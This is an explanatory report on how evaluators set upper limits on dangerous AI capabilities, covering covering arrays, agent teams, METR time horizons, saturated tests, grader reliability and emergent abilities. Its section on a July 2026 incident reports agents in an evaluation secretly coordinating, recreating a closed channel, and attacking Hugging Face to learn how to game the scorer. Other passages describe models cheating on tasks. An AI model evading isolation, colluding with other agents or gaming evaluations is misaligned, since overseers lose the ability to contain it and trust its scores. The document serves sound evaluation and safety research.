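These gains multiply, as in the chain formula. Each tool raises the success rate 800-fold whether or not the other is present, but the starting rate is so low that it stays very low with only one tool. The danger therefore doesn't show up in completion rates until both tools are in place, but it shows up earlier in a record of milestones. With the search tool alone, 80% of runs would get past step 8 and then stop at step 15, so she would know what to add next.

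### Covering every pair in eight configurations

With 20 optional components, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 possible configurations. At 300 attempts per configuration and $10 an attempt, testing every configuration would cost about $3.1 billion. Researchers can test every combination only when there are few components. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), a study of interference between the parts of a scaffold, tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-review. A sixth component would have doubled the number of combinations. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools.

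An evaluator needs to test some smaller configurations as well as the one with everything switched on, because extra components can distract a model or use up its budget. If they never made a system worse, testing the full configuration would be enough, since it would do at least as well as any smaller one.

Software testers choose which configurations to test with a covering array, a table in which each row is one configuration and every combination of a given number of settings appears in at least one row. An example in Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) has two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. Four of the eight possible configurations are enough to include every pair of settings.

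For 20 components that are each on or off, eight configurations are enough to test every pair in all four on/off combinations. One configuration has everything off. Each component is on in four of the other seven, and no two components have the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four configurations from seven, which is enough for 20 components. Any two of these choices overlap, so every pair is on together at least once. They also differ, so each component in a pair is on without the other at least once. Covering every triple in the same way takes 18 configurations.

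NIST's studies of software failures between 1999 and 2004 support testing only small combinations of factors. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in one web server, single values caused about 40% of failures, pairs caused another 30%, and three or fewer factors accounted for almost 90%. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, gives an example of a two-factor fault in a medical device, which failed only when its altitude setting was zero and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute.

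According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, none of the failures in thousands of reports involved more than six interacting variables. If no failure needs more than six factors, testing every combination of six is in a sense as good as testing everything. NIST calls this "effectively exhaustive", but says it isn't guaranteed to find every defect.

### What changes when the software is an AI system

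A conventional software fault usually appears whenever its conditions are met, so one run per configuration may be enough. An AI system may succeed in only 2% of attempts even under the right conditions, and ten attempts would then miss the ability 82% of the time. Covering arrays can still find large interactions with few attempts. If a pair of tools raises the success rate to 64%, ten attempts will almost certainly include a success. But to support an upper limit of 1% on the success rate in all eight configurations, the evaluator needs about 300 attempts at each, which costs $24,000 in total.

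An array guarantees that each pair of components appears in a test, but not that the pair's effect will be visible, because other components can interfere. NIST (2019) contrasts software tests, where interactions affect the path through a program, with traditional experiments, where they usually raise or lower a continuous result. An AI system's success rate behaves more like the result of a traditional experiment. In the seven configurations where anything is on, an average of about 11 of the 20 components are on together. If one of the others disrupts the model's work, it can hide what a dangerous pair would do by itself.

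The limit of six factors was observed for faults in conventional software, and an AI system's abilities may depend on more than six components. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that researchers have used covering arrays to produce varied tests for deep-learning systems, but not to predict how interactions affect a system's behaviour.

Even the guarantee of covering every pair depends on how the evaluator defines the factors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, describes testers altering both the image and the text. If each version of the image is a value of one factor and each version of the text is a value of another, covering every pair means testing every image version with every text version. If the testers instead treat the kind of alteration and its severity as separate factors, they can use a smaller array, but many specific pairings of image and text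 may never appear. Partly for this reason, *M$^3$-Test* judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes instead of by coverage alone. Similarly, an evaluator who records memory only as "on" or "off" may test a small notebook and miss what a large database would do.

### Skills that a model combines

A model also combines its own skills, which nobody can switch on and off. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) summarises a theory by Arora and Goyal of how these combinations arise. The theory assumes that each short piece of text draws on a random combination of basic skills. Under this and other assumptions, a model that gets better at predicting text also gets better at combining skills, including in combinations its training never demonstrated. In the theory, the number of skills a model can combine roughly doubles when it is scaled up tenfold.

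If the theory is right and a model can combine two skills, a model ten times as large can combine four. A list of 1,000 skills contains about 500,000 possible pairs and about 41 billion possible sets of four, far too many for any test to include.

Yu and colleagues tested the ability by drawing at random from 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. Each model had to write a short text on the chosen topic that used the chosen skills, with one fewer sentence than there were skills. The task is hard for people too, and the researchers needed over seven minutes on average for four skills. The table shows how often the best of three texts by each model earned full marks from GPT-4.

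| Skills combined | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 53% | 28% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | 52% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 4% | not tested |
| 6 | 29% | not tested | not tested |

The scores are now out of date, but how they fall when skills are combined is still informative. When asked to combine six skills, GPT-4 earned 84% of the points for individual skills but full marks only 29% of the time. If it had shown each skill independently 84% of the time, it would have shown all six 35% of the time, so multiplication explains most of the fall. Multiplication also magnifies improvements. Under the same assumption, a successor that showed each skill 95% of the time would show all six 74% of the time, while a test of single skills would show a gain of only 11 points.

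Ordinary benchmarks did not predict these results well. Tigerbot-70B-Chat ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard, but got full marks on only 6% of the two-skill tasks. Performance is also not limited to combinations found in the training text. Yu and colleagues estimate that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers combined skills and topics that had never appeared together there. The grading is less reliable. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat gave full marks to 90% of its own two-skill answers, while GPT-4 gave full marks to 28% of them.

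An evaluator should also test whether a little training would improve a model's ability to combine skills. Preliminary results from Yu and colleagues suggest that it helps to some extent. The evaluator could copy the design of *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), which trains a model on combinations of one to three skills, then tests it on combinations of up to five, including skills left out of the training.

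### When more agents help and when they get in the way

Agents working together can divide up a task and check one another's work, but they can also waste effort. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. In an independent team, the agents work separately and their answers are combined without being compared. A hybrid team has a central agent, but the other agents can also talk to one another. The study covered nine models and 260 configurations. Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and total budget.

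On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse. Single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time, the best kind of team 34.6% and teams of independent agents 17.0%. One task took a single agent three moves. A team split it into looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and making the object. Only the last job needed its own agent, and the messages between agents used up the budget.

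Teams of agents tended to bring little benefit, or do harm, once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. But the tasks that matter most for setting an upper limit on performance are those a single agent rarely completes, and teams can still help with these. In the financial test, Google's models succeeded 28% of the time alone and 74% in centralised teams, so a limit based on the single agents would have been far too low.

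The fixed budget makes the comparison fair but the results a poor guide to what a large team could do, because someone who runs more agents usually pays for more tokens too. Each trial used about 4,800 tokens on average, while AISI's attacks on practice networks used up to 100 million. The teams also had no more than nine agents, and on two of the benchmarks each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks, so the scores are typically uncertain by 20 points either way.

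*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern when teams of agents built web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, and rose again in larger teams as coordination took up more of the work. This finding is about efficiency, and an attacker with enough money could still run 100 agents inefficiently.

Sharing results can matter far more than the number of agents. Suppose a task has five obstacles in a row, and an agent gets past each one 10% of the time. A lone agent completes the task once in 100,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one of 50 agents working separately completes it is 0.05%. Now suppose that whenever one agent gets past an obstacle, it tells the others how. The chance that at least one of the 50 gets past a given obstacle is 99.5%, so the chance that the group gets past all five is about 97%. This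 assumes that the agents can recognise a real solution and reuse it, and the group will do much worse if they pass on mistakes as readily as solutions.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to communicate. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than steal the answers.

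The agents worked together in ways that testing one agent at a time could not have shown. They divided up the work. During its active periods, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but gave the group information. In some cases an agent arranged for others to learn what happened after its own run had ended, which no agent could have done alone.

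It is harder to say how much the group added to what its members could do alone. METR judged that the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, but said that confirming this would take further experiments. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR examined, and some of their coordination may have been a distraction. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and it describes them as often unreliable. The incident is good evidence that groups can behave in ways that single-agent tests miss, but weaker evidence of how much more a group can do.

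Communication between agents also breaks the zero-success bound's assumption that attempts are independent. If 1,200 agents all failed, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.25%, but that bound would be invalid if they had followed the same bad advice. An evaluator has to check that attempts were independent before counting them.

### Choosing what to test

The evaluator should begin with the deployed configuration, meaning the exact model, tools, permissions, memory and number of agents that users will get, and then add what users could plausibly connect themselves. A penetration tester's usual tools deserve a full series of 300 attempts, while a calendar and a recipe finder probably don't. She should also ask specialists which combinations a real attacker would try.

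If milestone records show that two tools clear different obstacles, she tests them together, even if neither has produced a completed run. For components she has no strong view about, she can run each of the covering array's eight configurations ten times, then run a configuration with everything switched on ten times. These 90 attempts won't support a low limit, but they will probably reveal any pair of components that makes a large difference, unless another component masks it. She then makes 300 fresh attempts with each configuration that looks dangerous.

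If users can run several agents, an evaluator should test groups of different sizes, with and without shared messages, and give larger groups larger budgets. Groups need stronger containment than single agents, and she should record everything they send one another. If the agents are supposed to be isolated, she should test whether they are. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI discovered agents coordinating through shared infrastructure weeks before the attack. It fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but the agents recreated the channel within days.

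CSIS also recommends reassessing a system after any material change in its performance. The evaluator can't know whether a new component has changed performance without testing, so she should retest whenever someone adds one. A twenty-first component creates 20 new pairs and 190 new triples, and doubles the number of possible configurations. In the covering array, the new component is on in four of the eight configurations, so she has to rerun only those four. She also has to repeat her full series on the deployed configuration if it includes the new component.

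## Measure a system that solves almost the whole test

Suppose a later version of the system, tested with search and memory switched on, completes the 20-step task in 294 of 300 attempts. The evaluator can now be sure that the system can break into a network like this one. She can't say whether it could get through a 40-step network, or one with defenders watching, because her test contains nothing harder. She now has a lower limit on what the system can do, whereas the earlier 300 failures gave her only an upper limit.

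A test in this state is saturated, meaning that systems solve nearly all of it and it no longer tells them apart.

### How much one task reveals

In the standard examination model, the chance of success p depends on the gap between a system's capability and the task's difficulty. Each attempt then gives an amount of information about the capability equal to

I = a² · p(1 − p)

Here a is again how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get harder. The standard error of the estimated capability is one divided by the square root of the total information. The product p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the system succeeds half the time, and shrinks towards zero as the result becomes easier to predict.

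| Success rate | Information, compared with a task solved half the time | Tasks needed to match 100 tasks solved half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100 |
| 80% | 64% | 156 |
| 90% | 36% | 278 |
| 98% | 7.8% (about one thirteenth) | 1,276 |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | about 25,000 |

The formula is symmetric, so a task the system solves 2% of the time gives as little information as one it solves 98% of the time.

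A perfect score sets no upper limit on the estimate of a system's capability. If a system solves 20 out of 20 equally difficult tasks, the evaluator can conclude at 95% confidence that its success rate on such tasks is at least 86%. If a = 1, that corresponds to a capability at least 1.8 units above the tasks' difficulty. A capability 10 or 100 units above it would make a perfect score even more likely.

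Faulty tasks can hide this by capping the score below 100%. If 2 tasks in 100 have a wrong answer key, a system that solves every task correctly scores 98%, the same as a system that fails the two hardest tasks on a test with a correct key. The evaluator therefore has to read the last few failures before treating them as evidence of a limit.

### How METR turns human working time into a score

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in hours of skilled human work. It is the best-known attempt to express capability in units that people can interpret. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR obtains it.

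1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. If METR has no usable times for a task, someone who knows the field estimates its length.
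3. It adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent several times on each task in a separate, larger set.
4. It searches the records for cheating with language models and keywords, and human reviewers decide how to score the suspicious runs.
5. It fits a curve to the results, P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the length of the task. The fit chooses h and β for each model. Tasks from a large family of similar tasks count for less.
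6. It reads off the horizons. At t = h the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β).
7. It draws families of tasks, then tasks, then attempts at random from the data and repeats the fit many times. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval.

This is the examination model with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which imply a β of about 0.58. The same curve predicts that Opus 4.5 succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 20-hour tasks, so the longest task it can do is much longer than its 50% horizon.

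A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times are least certain for the long tasks, which matter most for an upper limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times, and the rest are estimates. The measured times are biased in both directions. Counting only successful attempts leaves out the people who gave up, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. But the testers know less about the project than an employee who works on it every day, so they take longer. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects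 that the testers are a very small and biased sample.

### How METR lost its upper limit in 2026

The width of the interval around a horizon depends on how many tasks the system solves only some of the time. If the evaluator already knows that β is 0.6, close to the value for Claude Opus 4.5, then 100 independent tasks that the system solves half the time would fix its horizon to within a factor of about 1.9 either way, compared with a factor of about 10 for 100 tasks that it solves 98% of the time.

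METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. The upper end was so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and failed too few tasks to limit the estimate from above. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the 66-hour figure came entirely from extending the curve.

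In May 2026, METR reported a lower bound on Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of "at least 16 hours". On the same day, it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The next difficulty was cheating. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June were about 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. To see how one set of runs can give such different answers, suppose a system makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, completes 40 honestly, cheats in 40 and fails in 20.

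| Scoring of the 40 cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon if β is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| as failures | 40% | 8 hours |
| left out | 67% | 51 hours |
| as successes | 80% | 161 hours |

With such a shallow curve, doubling the success rate multiplies the horizon by 20.

Leaving out the cheating runs assumes that the system cheats as often on tasks it could have done honestly as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the resulting figure will be too high. Counting the runs as failures gives a sound lower bound on what the system can do honestly, and counting them as successes shows what the estimate would have been if every cheating run had been an honest success. An evaluator who needs a narrower range should close the loophole and run those tasks again.

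### How much the result depends on the method

In a March 2026 research note, METR examined how much its choice of methods affected its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. It had just corrected a fitting error that made every curve slightly too shallow and so raised recent models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

When a system solves almost the whole test, better results can lower its 50% horizon. In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can account for the model's occasional failures on very easy tasks only by becoming shallower throughout. A shallower curve falls more slowly at the far end, where few tasks constrain it, and so crosses the 50% line later.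 Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it crossed the line sooner.

| Change to the analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| none | 11 h 59 min |
| every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h |
| adjustment for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| unpublished tasks only, with the adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

Most of the drop on unpublished tasks came from leaving out RE-Bench, a set of five published research tasks. On four of them, the previous model succeeded in 0 to 50% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%. METR thinks the scores are genuine, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks. Even so, a few tasks moved the estimate by nearly five hours.

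The adjustment for errors in the task lengths is much less certain. METR found that 80% of individual human timings were within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. The tasks that look longest are therefore often shorter than they look, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. To correct for this, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated the trend back to zero error. It could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between 0 and 60%.

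All these figures are within the original interval of 5 to 66 hours, and all are below 12 hours. They make it more likely that the headline figure was too high than too low. But changing the analysis cannot make up for missing tasks, so the upper end of the interval remains poorly supported.

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. They used METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, and let the increase per doubling vary. Their statistical models made better predictions than a version of METR's curve for task families excluded from the fit, on all 12 measures they used.

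Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. A system can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with a fairly small improvement, but it needs a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the straight line that fits most of the existing ones. Results on shorter tasks fit equally well with another flat stretch beginning at 30 hours or with the line getting steeper there. In the first case, a system that has just mastered 30-hour tasks may need only a little more capability to do tasks several times as long. In the second, it may be close to its limit.

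More runs of the same tasks would add little information. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if every run were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have ended all in success or all in failure, but 83% did. After a model has solved a task twice, a third run will probably only confirm the result, and an evaluator learns more by spending the money on a new task.

### METR's longer tasks of November 2026

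On 20 November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It presents evidence about public models and the skills that could speed up AI research. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old one, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

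The update includes newer models. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Forty hours is longer than any task in the old suite, so the longer tasks have extended the measurable range upwards. However, "can finish" is still a lower bound. To know whether METR has recovered an upper limit, an evaluator would look for tasks that Astra usually fails and an interval whose upper end falls within the range of task lengths.

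The new lengths are at least partly estimates. If they are as rough as METR's earlier estimates, about one in five tasks estimated at 40 hours would take a person less than 10 hours or more than 160.

METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers, who scored them, considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results suggest that a week-long horizon on software tasks does not extend to research in general, which requires deciding what is worth doing.

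A task on which every model scores zero can't distinguish one model from another, just like a task on which every model succeeds. The evaluation-design task currently gives an upper limit for these models under this elicitation, but it can't show how close they are to producing something useful. A finer scale, such as the number of hours a researcher would need to repair each design, would show progress sooner.

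### Five ways to extend a full test

Longer tasks are one of several remedies, and each leaves something unmeasured.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks | about $12,000 to $40,000 to time four people on one 40-hour task | lengths become guesses, and the test fills up again |
| A stricter success rate | none, if the runs already exist | ignores rare successes |
| Comparison between models | little beyond the runs | gives no absolute level to set against a threshold |
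| An open-ended score | up to $10,000 per run in METR's trial | depends on an estimate of human costs |
| Unsolved problems | up to $300 per attempt in FrontierMath Erdős | nobody knows how hard they are |

The first cost follows from the rates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which are $75 to $250 an hour including bonuses. Thirty such tasks would cost $360,000 to $1.2 million if everyone finished. Time is also a constraint, because a 480-hour task takes testers three working months and the frontier models may have changed by then.

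Choosing tasks that take people longer is only one way to make a test harder. The evaluator could also add active defenders to her practice network or remove the weakness that every successful run exploited. She could then no longer measure difficulty in hours of human work, but she would again have a test that the system sometimes fails.

#### A stricter success rate

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but thinks the graph rests on a flawed premise. He objects to using human time to measure difficulty, and finds it odd to rate a system by the tasks it gets right only half the time. Requiring a higher success rate addresses the second objection and brings the measurement back within the range of the test. In METR's analysis, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour, a length at which the suite has many tasks.

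But an 80% horizon depends heavily on the statistical model. Zhao cites work by Moss in which the 80% horizon changed by about a factor of ten when the model allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. METR considers a 99% horizon impractical because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result.

A stricter pass mark is useful to an employer who wants to rely on a system, but a limit on dangerous capabilities needs a looser one, since an attacker may need only one success in 100 attempts. The evaluator would want the 1% horizon, the task length above which the system succeeds less than 1% of the time. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, that length is about 12,500 hours, or six working years. If β were 1 instead of 0.58, with the same 50% horizon, it would be about 480 hours, or 12 working weeks. No task in METR's suite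 was close to either length, so neither figure is evidence of what the model can do.

#### Comparison between models

An evaluator can also drop absolute units and estimate only how capable the models are relative to each other. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the estimated capability directly when the scale of human hours is in doubt. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which they cite, does not use human time as its unit, so it can combine many benchmarks in one score.

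Such a scale can show when a new model is well ahead of the last one, which may be a good reason to repeat the dangerous-capability tests. Hard tasks are still needed, because two models that solve 98 and 99 of the same 100 tasks may differ on only one of them.

#### The expenditure horizon

METR's expenditure horizon is based on the amount of improvement instead of pass or fail. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR compares how much a person and an AI agent must spend to get the same gain. The horizon is the budget at which the two cost the same, with the agent cheaper below it and the person cheaper above it.

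The trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR interviewed two leading contributors, asked a model to estimate the work behind each step, and estimated that every 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models then started from an already highly optimised version, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%.

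The result scales with the estimate of human costs, which METR calls very uncertain. Suppose an agent quickly reaches a gain of 1.3% and then stops improving. If human work costs $2,500 for each 1%, the agent's horizon is $3,250, the point where human and agent costs are equal. If human work really costs $5,000 for each 1%, the horizon doubles to $6,500, although the agent's work is the same. The trial also covers only one task, in which timing gives a clear measure of the result.

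Open-ended scores delay saturation but can't rule it out. If an agent outperformed people at every budget METR could afford to test, the two curves would never cross, and METR would again have only a lower bound. It could still compare agents by the size of their gains until no further improvement was possible in the contest.

#### Unsolved problems

A problem that nobody has solved cannot have a leaked answer when the test begins, and a system that solves it has shown something new. But failure is hard to interpret, because the problem may be slightly too hard for the system or may be impossible. FrontierMath Erdős, where GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems in the benchmark run, can still register large improvements but gives very little information about systems weaker than Astra. An evaluator also can't compare the system's performance with how long people take to solve such problems,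 and knows only that people had not yet solved them.

Harder versions of the practice network suit the evaluator's question best, because they are still connected to the harm she is worried about. She can use the other remedies to decide how urgently she needs to build the harder versions.

### When the grader is the limit

Every remedy needs some way to tell good work from bad. METR's horizons rely on automatic scoring, which restricts the suite to tasks with a checkable result. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead, and Witkin objects that automatic scoring makes the tasks less open-ended than real ones. Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that forecasts based on METR's trend greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks a system can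 do. His data show how systems performed on messy work in everyday use, but not the most they could do.

When people grade the work, their ability limits which differences the test can detect. A grader in effect sorts answers into groups and gives every answer in a group the same mark. Two systems whose answers differ only within a group will get the same score, however many tasks they attempt. For example, a novice marking chess analysis may put a good move and a brilliant one in the same group, and so could not tell a strong player from a world champion.

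Random grading mistakes compress the scale too. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of good answers and accepts 5% of bad ones. A system that is right 98% of the time would then score 93.2% on average, and one that is right 99.9% of the time would score 94.9%. The second system fails a twentieth as often, but the scores are less than two points apart. Even a perfect system would average only 95%, and someone who saw only the scores might mistake that for the limit of what AI can do.

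People can measure a system more capable than they are when its results are much easier to check than the work is to do. The novice can't judge the champion's analysis but can see who wins the game. A proof checker can confirm a proof that no mathematician would have found, and a stopwatch can time a training run that nobody understands. Most of the outcomes behind dangerous-capability thresholds are at least partly easy to check in this way. For example, an evaluator can tell whether the system reached the target machine in her network, even if she could not have reached it herself.

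The grader's ability matters more when the quality of the work shows only much later, as with the choice of a research direction. METR's staff would have reported the same result if they had rejected an original evaluation because they did not see its value. Since they found no useful designs at all, it is more likely for now that the designs were poor, but this explanation will become less likely as models improve.

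Even with automatic scoring, someone still has to recognise cheating. A program can confirm that the system reached the target machine, but not that it broke in rather than reading a password left over from building the test. METR's human reviewers judge suspicious runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that their judgements can change a horizon by a factor of more than 20.

Before relying on her graders, the evaluator can measure how often they miss such things. She mixes records with known faults, including planted examples of cheating, into the ones they review and counts how many they catch. If they catch 18 of 20, the exact 95% interval for their detection rate is about 68% to 99%. That interval applies only to tricks as subtle as the ones she could plant.

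## Predict a larger model from smaller ones

So far the evaluator has had a finished system to test. But a developer may have to choose safeguards for a larger model before its training ends, when she can test only the smaller models that came before it. If four of those have failed the 20-step task, she needs to know whether the next model, trained with ten times the compute, is likely to fail too.

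### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and developers average this over many tokens. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that gives the loss of a larger one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form:

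L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. If a developer splits compute optimally between them, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above E by the same factor. Suppose E is 1.7, the loss is now 2.7, and each tenfold increase removes 30% of the excess. The next three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, will have losses of 2.40, 2.19 and 2.04.

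*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that loss curves of this kind have held over more than seven orders of magnitude of compute. But if loss falls from 2.19 to 2.04, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model can break into her practice network.

### Abilities that appeared without warning

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

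Such a jump can break through an upper limit inferred from smaller models, as happened on Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands how a word is used in a sentence. Given one example to follow, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or its training objective, and proposed training a different kind of model. If they were right, larger models like GPT-3 would be expected to keep failing. But Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times the compute, beat chance without any such redesign.

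The model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed either. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) performed close to chance while a smaller version of PaLM (62 billion) did better. They suggest better training data as one possible reason. A rule such as "no model below 100 billion parameters can do this" may therefore become false within a year.

### How a smooth gain can look like a jump

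*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right independently, with the same probability. Exact-match scoring gives a point only if all five are right, so the score follows the chain formula. Token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct an answer, falls roughly in a straight line as that probability rises.

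| Tokens right | Answers entirely right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

In the middle column, an ability seems to appear between the third row and the fifth, though the model improved steadily throughout. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, the model in the first row would almost certainly score zero, and the model in the second row would score zero about a third of the time.

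Multiple-choice scoring can create a jump in another way, because it gives a point only when the right option has the highest probability. If a wrong option stays at 40% while the right one rises from 20% to 30% to 45%, the scores are zero, zero and one.

To test the argument, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave four GPT-3 models two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Performance on the same outputs jumped under exact match but improved steadily under token edit distance. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model was above chance on exact match. They also found that exact match and multiple-choice scoring accounted for more than 92% of the jumps other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. For one family of models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's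 probabilities are from the right answer.

This work shows that a jump in a score is not, by itself, evidence of a sudden change in the model, but it reanalysed existing models, so it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the score. Wei and colleagues had found that loss on six of the tasks improved while the scores stayed flat, but they could not use this to predict where the scores would start to rise.

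### When the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters

An attacker who completes 19 of the 20 steps has not broken into the network. The evaluator's threshold concerns completed attacks, so exact match is the right score for her. A sudden rise in that score is a sudden rise in danger, even if every underlying skill improved smoothly. The smooth measure is useful to her only if she can convert it into an exact-match score.

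Converting average edit distance to exact-match accuracy can fail badly. Suppose two models both average one wrong token per five-token answer, so they have the same average edit distance. The first makes exactly one mistake in every answer and scores 0% on exact match. The second gets 80% of its answers perfect and every token wrong in the rest, so it scores 80%.

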